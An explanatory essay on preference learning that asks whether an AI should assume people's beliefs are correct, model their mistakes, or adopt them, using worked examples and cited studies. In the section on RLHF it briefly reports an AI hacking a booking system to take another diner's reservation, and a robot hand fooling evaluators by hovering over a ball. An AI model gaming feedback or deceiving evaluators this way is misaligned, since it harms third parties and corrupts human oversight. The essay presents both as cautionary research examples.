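# Should an AI assume a person is right about the world, model the person's mistakes, or share them?

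## The question: what did the person believe when they chose?

Preference learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer what a person wants, usually from what the person does, such as the routes they take, the answers they rate highly, or the instructions they type. People act on both their goals and their beliefs, so inferring a goal from an action requires assuming something about what the person believed at the time. Researchers disagree about what an AI should assume, and about whose beliefs it should use when it later acts on the person's behalf.

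A woman leaves home at dinner time and walks to the corner shop, which she believes sells noodles. The shop switched to curry last month. A noodle bar she hasn't heard of has opened no further from her home. An observer who knows the shops but not the woman can explain her walk in two ways. She may want noodles and not know that the shop has changed, or she may want curry and know that the shop now sells it.

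Cognitive scientists have studied the same puzzle with food trucks. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) reuses a task from Baker and colleagues in which a student heads for a truck on the far side of a wall, and the truck turns out to be Lebanese. The student may like Lebanese food best and have known the truck was there, or may like Mexican food best and have wrongly expected a Mexican truck. A computer model of the task assigns some probability to both explanations. Baker's own model, which inferred beliefs and desires together, closely matched human subjects' guesses.

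The problem also occurs in ordinary software work. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe a user who sees an error about a missing Python package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment, so reinstalling doesn't help. In an exploratory study of real coding conversations, they judged about 47% of user instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and found that agents noticed the flaw and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Not all of these instructions reflect false beliefs, since an instruction can just leave something out, but it is not rare for people to ask for something other than what would help them.

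### The basic terms

A world model is a picture of what is true and of what each action would lead to. The woman's model has noodles on the corner, while the AI's has curry. The AI is right in this story, but a real system can be wrong, for example if it relies on an old listing and the person walked past the new sign this morning. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) includes simulations in which the human has the correct model of the task, the machine has the wrong one, and the human's overrides help the machine learn to act better.

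A reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is by the person's own goals. Say noodles are worth 2 to her and curry 1. Those numbers don't specify which shop sells what. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a serious objection to the practice of treating people as approximate maximisers of such a function, but the puzzle about the shop arises even for someone who accepts that practice.

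Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) trace the definition to Ng and Russell and point out its key assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal, meaning that it earns as much reward as possible. Even under that assumption, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward function is identifiable if the available data could in principle single it out, and one walk to the corner plainly isn't enough data to do so.

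Nobody behaves optimally all the time, so most methods soften the assumption to noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$C(a; s) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU_s[a]}$$

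where $EU_s[a]$ is the total reward the person can expect from the action and $\alpha$ sets how reliable they are. At $\alpha = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they approach perfect choice. If the woman knew what both shops sold, then with $\alpha = 1$ she would pick the noodle bar about 73% of the time and the curry shop 27%. With $\alpha = 3$ the noodle bar gets 95%.

An AI can use the same formula in reverse to infer her preferences from her choices. Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer noodles by one unit or curry by one unit. If it sets $\alpha$ to 1 and assumes she knows the facts, then after seeing her walk to the corner once, it will put a 73% probability on her preferring curry.

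Noisy rationality is a convenient simplification of how people choose. *AssistanceZero* (2025) compares assistants trained for a building task with eight different models of the human partner. Those trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational models did worst. The partners in that comparison were simulated, so the result is limited evidence about real people.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. The woman might compare two suggested walks and mark the one that ends at the corner shop as better because she expects noodles there. The training data would record only that she preferred that walk. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) raises the related possibility that people score an AI's actions by what they believe it can do, which may differ from what it can actually do.

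The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), puts the human and the AI into one model. They share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. The AI starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it by watching the human. It tries to get reward for the human without taking on the human's appetites. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot that sees someone wanting coffee every morning should not end up wanting coffee itself.

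In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A hidden number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 gives the weight the person puts on paperclips, and $1-\theta$ is the weight she puts on staples. She can make two items and chooses two staples. Suppose she would do this only when $\theta$ is below one third. The robot began by treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely, so its average estimate is now one sixth. It can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. By that estimate these are worth 75, 15 and 50, so it makes the staples.

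This game cannot represent a false belief, such as a woman's mistake about the corner shop. Both players see the current state of the world, both face the same rules for how actions change it, and the human's only private knowledge is $\theta$. Recent versions such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keep this structure, with the human's goal as the hidden quantity. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes the same limit, that assistance games primarily formalise uncertainty about objectives, and recommends that an AI also stay uncertain about how the person interprets the situation.

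In theory, it is not hard to include the person's beliefs in a model of their choices. In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) define a game where two agents share a reward function but disagree about the effects of actions. Their motivating example is a driver who overrides a self-driving car because she gives too much weight to rare events. They assume that the AI has the correct model.

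Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. If the woman tells a corrigible AI to cancel an order it placed at the noodle bar, it does so, even if it is fairly sure that she is thinking of the old shop. Researchers have studied this disposition with the off-switch game, which is related to the assistance game.

### Two decisions

Discussions of the noodle shop tend to treat "which beliefs should the AI use?" as one question. The AI has to answer it twice, though, first when it interprets what she did and again when it decides what to do for her. Write $b_{\text{read}}$ for the world model it uses in interpreting her and $b_{\text{plan}}$ for the one it uses in planning. It first updates its view of her reward function $R$ after seeing her action $a$:

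$$P(R \mid a) \propto P(a \mid R, b_{\text{read}})\, P(R)$$

and then picks the action of its own with the highest expected reward for her, working out the consequences with $b_{\text{plan}}$. Nothing in the mathematics forces the two to match.

Suppose that the AI's job is to order her dinner the next evening, before she has found out about the shop.

| Approach | Beliefs for reading her walk | Beliefs for planning | What it infers | What it does |
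|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming correctness | The AI's | The AI's | She wants curry | Orders curry from the corner shop |
| Belief modelling | Hers | The AI's | She wants noodles | Orders noodles from the noodle bar |
| Belief adoption | Hers | Hers | She wants noodles | Sends a noodle order to the corner shop |

In the fourth combination, the AI interprets her choice using its own beliefs but plans using hers. This has little to recommend it. The AI would conclude that she wants curry and then, following her map, avoid the one shop on the corner that has it.

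Belief modelling does best in the table partly because the story gives the AI the right facts about the shops and the right estimate of what she believes. If she had heard about the change and wanted a curry, belief modelling would bring her noodles she didn't ask for, because the AI wrongly assumed she hadn't heard. So which approach does worst depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs and how much harm it does. The general problem is called misspecification, a mismatch between how the AI assumes people behave and how they actually behave, and all three approaches are open to it.

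The case for belief adoption is stronger than the noodle example in the table suggests. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski starts from the idea that a person wants a helper to do what she prefers, where her preferences depend on her probabilities as well as her values. He calls this policy alignment and contrasts it with the usual plan, in which the AI learns her values and pursues them using its own beliefs. Her beliefs include beliefs about the AI. If she thinks it keeps better track of shops than she does, then by her own beliefs it should choose the shop, and she gets noodles for dinner. Belief adoption and belief modelling lead to different actions when she does not trust the AI's information, or would not trust it if she knew what the AI was about to do.

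### What "assuming the human is correct" can mean

The phrase has two readings, which lead to opposite conclusions about what the woman wants for dinner. The first, assuming correctness, is that the human knows whatever the AI knows. The AI is sure that the corner shop sells curry, so it concludes that she knows this too and wants curry. The second, belief adoption, is that the AI takes on the human's view of the facts. She thinks the shop sells noodles, so the AI proceeds as if it does. The two readings coincide when the person and the AI agree about the world, which is probably why people still use the phrase.

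*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives a hospital example in which assuming that a person's beliefs are correct can lead to odd conclusions. Alice, a doctor, prescribes penicillin to Charlie. Her intern Bob knows that Charlie has had severe allergic reactions to it. If Bob assumes that Alice's beliefs are correct, he must conclude that either she wants to harm Charlie or Charlie is no longer allergic. Critch and Krueger suggest that it is more sensible to infer that Alice doesn't know about the allergy, which will probably lead Bob to ask her.

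Alice is a doctor and may have seen a newer test, so her prescription is some evidence that Charlie is no longer allergic. Bob could reasonably shift his own opinion a little. An AI could likewise treat the woman's confident walk towards the corner as some evidence that its listing is out of date. This resembles belief adoption, but the AI would still be planning with its own beliefs, after learning something from hers. Under belief adoption, it plans with her beliefs even when its own evidence, including what it learned from her, suggests they are wrong.

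### Commands, slips and unusual tastes

An AI can obey someone without agreeing with them. If the woman says "take me to the corner shop", an AI can take her there while remaining certain that she will find curry. *Should robots be obedient?* (2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow. The car should yield, but it can do so without changing its estimate of how slippery the road is.

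Critch and Krueger make the distinction with two rules an AI might follow. Under the first, it defers to the human's beliefs when the human is more likely to be right. Under the second, it defers whenever the human will believe that it should have. The rules lead to very different behavior when the human is mistaken and wants deference anyway, for instance as a policy to keep people in control. Both still require the AI to work out what the human believes.

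The last confusion is between random slips and false beliefs, either of which can make someone's choice look wrong to a better-informed observer. If the woman meant to go to the noodle bar and turned the wrong way, that was a random slip. Noisy rationality allows for such slips, and they should average out over repeated choices. A false belief biases her choices in the same direction every time until something corrects it. Say she looks up the route to the corner shop on five rainy evenings but stays in each time, so she never discovers the curry. If she knew the facts and preferred noodles by one unit, then with $\alpha = 1$ the chance of her picking the corner shop five times in a row would be about 1 in 700. With each lookup, an AI that allows only for slips will therefore become more confident that she prefers curry, even though all five lookups came from the same mistake.

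She may also have an unusual taste and prefer this shop's curry, which everyone else on the street finds inedible. In that case, telling her what the shop sells would not change her choice, whereas someone who wanted noodles and wrongly thought the shop sold them would go to the noodle bar instead.

People can know the facts and still act against their goals. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The smoker may have no false beliefs, and the behaviour is too regular to be a slip, but an AI that inferred a simple preference for smoking would miss what the person values. Their model therefore gives each simulated person separate settings for beliefs, rewards, noise and susceptibility to temptation, and infers them together.

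There is also a noodle shop, which is closed. A person who may not know this takes a long route and ends up at a vegetarian café. She could be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route, choosing erratically, or hoping for noodles. If she firmly believes the noodle shop is open, her path is best explained by her liking noodles a lot. If she believes it is closed, her path doesn't show how much she likes them.

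## The case for assuming the person is right

Most preference-learning methods assume, usually implicitly, that the person is right about the world. Although this assumption leads the AI to bring the woman curry when she wanted noodles, there is a reasonable case for making it.

### The standard choice rule

Researchers usually connect what someone wants to what they do with noisy rationality. Written out in full, the rule gives a person in state $s$ with reward function $R$ this probability of taking action $a$:

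$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, Q_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q_R(s,a')\big)}, \qquad Q_R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + V_R(s')\big]$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the value of the action, the reward she can expect if she takes it and then does as well as possible. $V_R(s')$ is the reward still to come after she reaches $s'$. The rationality parameter $\alpha$ works as before, though many papers write it as $\beta$.

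The world model is $T$, the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The rule allows for her choosing badly, but it has no separate $T$ for what she thinks will happen, so the AI uses its own. Walking to the corner leads to curry according to the AI's $T$, so the walk is evidence for reward functions that value curry.

The rule applies to more than walking. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and use of the off switch. For each kind of behaviour, they specify the options the person had and what the robot would do under each one. They treat someone who presses the off switch as preferring that the robot stop there rather than finish what it was doing. The comparison uses what the robot was actually going to do, which may not be what the person feared. They also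 derive the rule from a modest premise, that a person's choices are on average within some fixed distance of the best. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this premise, the noisily rational rule adds the fewest further assumptions.

RLHF typically uses the rule with two options. A labeller compares responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, and under the Bradley-Terry model the chance that she prefers $y_1$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))})$, where $r$ is the reward of a response. The labeller judges what she believes each response to be, but training applies her judgement to the actual response. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an AI asked to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which rewards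 the hack.

This is still the default in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the Bradley-Terry model as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models, but warns that labellers may reward confident answers that are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the model as a workable local approximation that doesn't require believing human values are really single numbers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists known violations of the model's assumptions, including circular preferences and annotators who want different things.

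*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person could follow the rule perfectly only if she had perfect estimates of what each action was worth. But the paper also shows that the rule lets an observer infer more about the preferences of someone who is still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, it can work out her preferred action in each state but nothing general about the rest of her preferences. If she is noisily rational, the observer can put a limit on its error about the whole reward function, and that limit depends on how often she visits each state.

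Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, assume that only the AI has a wrong model of the world. They study learning from comparisons when the AI must estimate the state of the world from noisy observations. The labels reflect the probabilities that a perfect reasoner with the true world model would assign, while the AI calculates its own probabilities from a partly wrong model. Their bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that shrinks as people supply more comparisons and another, due to the AI's faulty world model, that more comparisons won't remove.

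A few recent proposals do model what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball and looked to people watching the video as if it had grasped the ball. They suggest treating the evaluators' praise as praise for grasping, since that is what the evaluators thought they saw. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* keeps the exponential form of the rule but replaces the value of acting optimally with the value of acting as the labeller expects the AI to act.

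### Surprising choices as evidence

People often know things that the AI doesn't. *People as Sensors* (2017) applies this to driving. It uses recordings of people in a vehicle simulator to model how drivers behave around pedestrians, so that a self-driving car can infer from another driver's actions that there is a pedestrian it can't see. A follow-up, *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021), gives sharp braking as an example of such an action.

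Suppose the car puts a 5% chance on someone crossing behind a parked van. A driver in the next lane, who can see past the van, brakes hard. Say that drivers in her position do this 90% of the time when someone is there and 3% of the time when nobody is. The probability of a pedestrian is now

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.03} \approx 0.61$$

A car that treated the braking as the driver's mistake would leave the probability at 5% and might hit someone. The calculation allows for her mistakes, because the 3% covers the times she brakes for a shadow. If she braked for shadows 20% of the time, her braking would raise the probability only to 19%.

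The car learns so much because it already knows that the driver wants to keep moving without hitting anyone. In the noodle shop example, the AI is also unsure about her tastes. Suppose it is 80% confident that its listing is right, and thinks that otherwise the corner shop still sells noodles. It assumes that she knows which is true, that she prefers one dish to the other by one unit, and that $\alpha$ is 3. If it has no idea which dish she prefers, seeing her walk to the corner leaves its confidence in the listing at exactly 80%. If it was already 90% sure that she prefers noodles, its confidence drops to about 52%. The AI can therefore learn about the shop from her choice only if it already knows something about her tastes.

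This is the best version of assuming correctness, because the AI assumes she knows the truth, not just that she agrees with its listing. An AI certain of the listing would learn nothing from her about the shop. The argument also requires her belief to depend on what the shop actually sells. If she last passed the shop two months ago, she would walk there whatever it sells now, so her walk is no evidence about the current menu. If she passed it this morning, the AI should probably give her walk more weight than its listing.

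### Why a simpler model can do better

Even an AI with better facts than the person might do worse by modeling her mistakes, because its model of them can be wrong. Some evidence for this comes from research on a different complication, that people sometimes act in order to teach.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two robots that learn a goal by watching a person. The literal robot assumes she is just doing the task, with some random error, while the pedagogic robot assumes she is choosing her actions to teach it. In their example, the robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and needs to learn whether walking on the grass is too. When grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts from even odds and sees someone on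 the pavement, the literal robot puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third, but the pedagogic robot rules it out, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person wasn't teaching.

They prove that the literal robot is the safer choice in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff $U$:

$$U(\text{teacher, pedagogic}) \ge U(\text{teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher, pedagogic})$$

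The outer inequalities hold because each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it expects. The middle one follows from the assumption that a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher does. So a robot that mistakes a teacher for a non-teacher never does worse than one that makes the reverse mistake.

Milli and Dragan then checked this against data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, with 60 participants from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would see their route and then play on a separate grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The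 robots had to guess the right reward function from the routes.

As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with non-teachers than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

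Part of the explanation is that real people varied. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the non-teaching group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. In a simulated population with that 70% mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Milli and Dragan also simulated people who switch between teaching and simply doing the task from one move to the next. The pedagogic robot got 97% when everyone switched at the same rate, but 90% when the rates were fitted to each individual. This variation can't be the whole explanation, because even at 90% the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the study didn't identify.

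A more accurate model of people does not necessarily improve a robot's guesses about their goals. The mixture of teaching and non-teaching predicted the teaching group's routes much better than either pure model, but giving it to the pedagogic robot didn't improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can even make the guesses worse. Suppose three people have goal A and six have goal B. Those with goal A produce behaviour 1 twice and behaviour 2 once, while those with goal B produce behaviour 2 twice and behaviour 3 four times. For people with goal B, an accurate model gives behaviour 2 a probability of one third, and an inaccurate model gives it two thirds. The models agree about goal A. The observed behaviour is four times as probable under the accurate model.

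Only behaviour 2 leaves any doubt about the goal, though. On seeing it, the accurate model gives A and B even odds, and the inaccurate one gives B odds of two to one. Two of the three people who showed behaviour 2 did have goal B, so the inaccurate model assigns the true goals a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125. It does better by luck, because both models start from even odds on A and B although B is twice as common in the data, and the inaccurate model's mistake cancels that error. The example proves that good prediction doesn't guarantee good inference, but it gives no general reason to expect cruder models to do better.

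None of this research concerns false beliefs, since both robots assume that people know the true value of each move. The proof doesn't extend to false beliefs either. Its middle step would require a mistaken person to do at least as well as an informed one when the AI assumes the person is right, and the woman with the outdated idea of the corner shop does worse. The simple assumption was the cautious one with the grass, but in the noodle story it makes the AI 73% sure of the wrong dish. The practical warning still applies, because people differ in what they know, and an AI built around one particular mistake will misread everyone who doesn't make it.

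An AI can also easily make the simple model more tolerant of mistakes by estimating $\alpha$ instead of assuming that people are reliable. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisily rational model with a fitted parameter can approximate many known systematic biases, and that overestimating the parameter is especially harmful. In the example of the woman who looks up the route to the corner shop on five rainy evenings, an AI that starts from even odds ends up 99% sure that she prefers curry if $\alpha$ is 1, but 73% sure if $\alpha$ is 0.2. A lower $\alpha$ only delays the error, because after enough such evenings the AI will again be sure that she prefers curry.

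Rohin Shah, who has tried to learn people's biases with neural networks, makes a similar case for the simple rule on the podcast AXRP. He thinks a model of people mainly needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and the noisily rational rule does both. In his experiments with simulated people, a network that learned their goals and their way of planning together, with no further assumptions, could reproduce their behaviour, but acting on the learned goals earned about zero reward on average. One approach that worked reasonably well was to start the network with near-perfect planning and let the data adjust it. Shah accepts that an AI using the simple rule will still tend to treat repeated mistakes as what people want.

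### Wishes that look like confusion

Once an AI can attribute mistakes to people, it can also explain away things they really want. Suppose the woman wants a curry, so she cancels the noodle order and asks for something from the corner shop. An AI that models her beliefs may decide that she still thinks the shop sells noodles. The more certain the AI is of its own facts, the more of its disagreements with her it will attribute to her being wrong.

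Defenders of assuming correctness would not let the AI conclude that a person's objection rests on a factual mistake. If it has to treat her as knowing the facts, her objection can only change its estimate of what she wants. Jeon and colleagues treat the off switch this way. When someone switches a robot off in a panic, it should infer that its plan was terrible by her standards, rather than that she panicked over nothing, and avoid the same plan in future.

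A defender can add that one kind of error is easier to correct than the other. If the AI mistakes a false belief for a real preference, the woman gets a curry she didn't want and complains, and the AI counts her complaint as evidence about her tastes. But if it mistakes a real preference for a false belief, it may treat her complaint as more of the same confusion. People with unusual wishes, such as a patient who fully understands a treatment and refuses it, are the most exposed to this second error. On this view, some unwanted curries are acceptable if they spare people from having to convince an AI that they mean what they say.

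## The case for modelling what the person actually believes

An AI that never attributes a factual mistake to anyone has to explain the results of people's mistakes some other way, usually as odd tastes. For example, a driver who brakes too late on an icy road and skids past a junction may have thought the road was dry and braked at the right moment for a dry road. An observer who realises this can work out that she was trying to stop at the junction.

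In belief modelling, the AI looks for a combination of beliefs and goals that would make the person's behaviour sensible. But her beliefs are as hidden as her goals. Researchers have tried inferring the two together, learning people's beliefs by watching them do tasks whose goal is already known, and using what an evaluator could see to work out what she must have believed.

### Inferring beliefs and tastes together

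In the model that Evans and colleagues built, five settings define a simulated person:

$$\theta = \big(p(s),\; U,\; Y,\; k,\; \alpha\big)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability she assigns to each possible state of the world, for example that a certain shop is open. $U$ is her reward function and $\alpha$ is her reliability, as before. The other two settings, $k$ and $Y$, cover temptation. A reward that arrives after a delay of $d$ steps counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, so a higher $k$ means more impatience. $Y$ specifies whether she discounts in this way and, if so, whether she foresees how it will affect her later choices.

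This kind of discounting makes people inconsistent. Someone may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A naive planner doesn't expect to change her mind, while a sophisticated one does and plans ahead to avoid the temptation.

The simulated person acts by repeating three steps. She updates her beliefs on what she observes, using $p(s \mid o) \propto p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$. She then works out the expected reward of each action by those beliefs, with the discount applied. Finally she chooses by the noisily rational rule. To learn about a real person, the computer runs this in reverse. It tries many combinations of the five settings, calculates how probable each one makes the observed path, and weights them accordingly:

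$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Without temptation, the calculation is short enough to do by hand for the woman who walks to the corner shop. Suppose the AI starts with even odds on whether she prefers noodles or curry by one unit, sets $\alpha$ to 1, and thinks there is an 80% chance that she hasn't heard about the new menu. She therefore has a 73% chance of walking to whichever shop she believes sells her favourite. After seeing her walk to the corner, the AI is left with four explanations:

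| | Hasn't heard about the change | Knows about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers noodles | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Prefers curry | 21.5% | 14.6% |

The model now gives noodles a probability of about 64%, compared with 27% for an AI that assumes her beliefs are correct. If she then reads the menu in the window, looks up the noodle bar and goes there instead, the probability rises to 83%, because the model treats her as knowing the true facts from the moment she reads the menu. An AI that assumed she had known them all along would treat her walk and her departure as two choices that cancel out, and arrive at 50%.

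Joint inference also allows for the woman being right, since it leaves a 36% chance in the table that she wants curry. If she then asks for curry by name, her request is evidence that she wants it, whatever she believes about the shops. An AI risks mistaking a real wish for confusion if it starts out nearly certain of what she believes, or if it treats even a plain request as a sign of confusion.

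Evans and colleagues tested whether their model draws the same inferences as people do. In one scenario, Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she is a naive planner, the model infers that she values the café more than the doughnuts, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

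In the first experiment, 120 people saw paths like these, knowing that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café on two earlier outings. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second experiment, people had no information about what the walker knew or about earlier outings. Alice's path was explained by 31 people, and 40 explained the longer route, which this time passed a closed noodle shop. One person wrote that the walker had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The researchers translated such explanations into the model's terms, where wrongly expecting the shop to be open meant assigning a probability above 85% to its being open.

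People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations for each path, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. The model did so because temptation produces these paths only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. An AI that assumed the person's knowledge was accurate would have had to rule out false beliefs, one of the explanations people rated highest.

The third experiment is about temptation rather than false beliefs. Fifty people saw a walker eat doughnuts on two outings and eat at the café on one, and 54% of them judged that the walker preferred the café. The model gave a 59% probability to that preference, while a version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 54% and 59% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error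 of 7 percentage points on the 54%, though the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. With either margin, people may have been evenly split.

All three experiments measure agreement with human intuition. The walkers were fictional, so no one could check the answers against their real preferences, and Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority for further work. The method also depends on the AI's starting guess about what people know. If the AI had given the woman a 50% chance of having heard about the menu, it would have learned nothing about her tastes from her walk to the corner.

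### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

A starting guess matters less if the AI can measure a person's beliefs separately. One way is to watch what she does when her goal is known. If noodles are on the woman's shopping list and she sets off for the corner shop, she evidently thinks it sells them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) present an algorithm that uses tasks with known rewards to learn what a person thinks each action does. It then uses those beliefs to interpret the same person's actions on tasks where the goal is unknown.

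One experiment tested this with a simulated user who had the controls mixed up. The user moves around a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, but the button they think moves left might actually move down. Suppose the AI knows that the target is on the left. The user keeps pressing "left" and moving down, which only makes sense if they expect the button to move them left. Later, the user presses the same button when the AI doesn't know the target. An AI that assumes the user is right about the controls would infer that the target is below, while one that has learned the user's beliefs infers that the target is to the left and can press the button that actually moves there.

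Recording what happens after each press wouldn't reveal those beliefs, because it would only show what the buttons really do. The algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, instead looks for the rules under which the presses would have been sensible. For each training task $i$ with known reward $R_i$, it assumes the noisily rational rule, $\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q_i(s,a)}$, with

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

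where $V_i(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_i(s,a)}$ and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Here $T$ stands for the user's beliefs about what actions do. The unknown has moved from the reward to the world model.

The algorithm starts with a guess at $T$, shared by all the tasks, and a guess at $Q_i$ for each task. It then adjusts them all to reduce this cost:

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

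The first part is large when the guesses make the user's actual choices improbable. In the second part, $\delta_i$ is the gap between the two sides of the equation for $Q_i$, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty for that gap. Without this penalty, the algorithm could set $Q_i$ freely to fit the choices and learn nothing about $T$.

One known task isn't enough, because the algorithm could explain every press by supposing that the user thinks all the buttons lead straight to the target. Using several targets in different places rules this out, since no single effect of a button would take the user to all of them. A second safeguard is to assume that the user expects each button to do something that one of the buttons really does.

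More training tasks made the learned beliefs more accurate. The algorithm unscrambled controls more easily when they were mixed up in the same way everywhere than when the mix-up changed from square to square. The second safeguard helped in the easier case and had mixed effects in the harder one. In another simulation, the user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, so it either swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user was ignoring inertia, and with its help the simulated user mostly went directly to the target.

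The simulation closest to preference learning used the mixed-up controls again, but the task was to infer the user's reward function. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the user knows what the buttons do, failed. It succeeded once it used the beliefs that Reddy and colleagues had inferred from the known tasks. A rival method that tried to learn the rewards and beliefs simultaneously did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, which is consistent with a general proof that different goals can explain the same behaviour. The algorithm's main assumption is that people act almost perfectly on their beliefs, and the simulated users were built to do so, so the tests show that it works when that assumption is true.

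#### Landing a spacecraft with someone else's physics

To see whether real people fit the assumption, Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses three engines to land a craft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and used the algorithm to find which best explained how people played.

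It settled on a slower game than the real one. A slower game has weaker forces, and people did appear to play as though gravity were weaker than it was, so they often hit the ground. The assistance then translated each command. When a player in state $s_t$ gave the command $a^h_t$, the AI took the action

$$a_t = \arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\text{player}}(\cdot \mid s_t, a^h_t) \,\big\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s_t, a)\big)$$

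where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In words, it predicted where the player expected the craft to go next and chose the action that would really take it closest to there. The AI didn't need to know where the player wanted to land.

With assistance, people landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. The statistical tests gave $F(1,11) = 109.58$ for successes and $126.33$ for crashes, both with $p < 0.0001$. The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and people went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them keep it steady by switching quickly between engines. They also rated their experience on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

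| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I enjoyed playing the game" | 3.92 | 5.92 |

The change on the second statement wasn't statistically significant. So people noticed little difference in whether the game did what they pressed, but a large difference in whether it did what they meant, which is the purpose of translating their commands. Their rating for not crashing was still below the midpoint, so the assistance didn't make the game easy.

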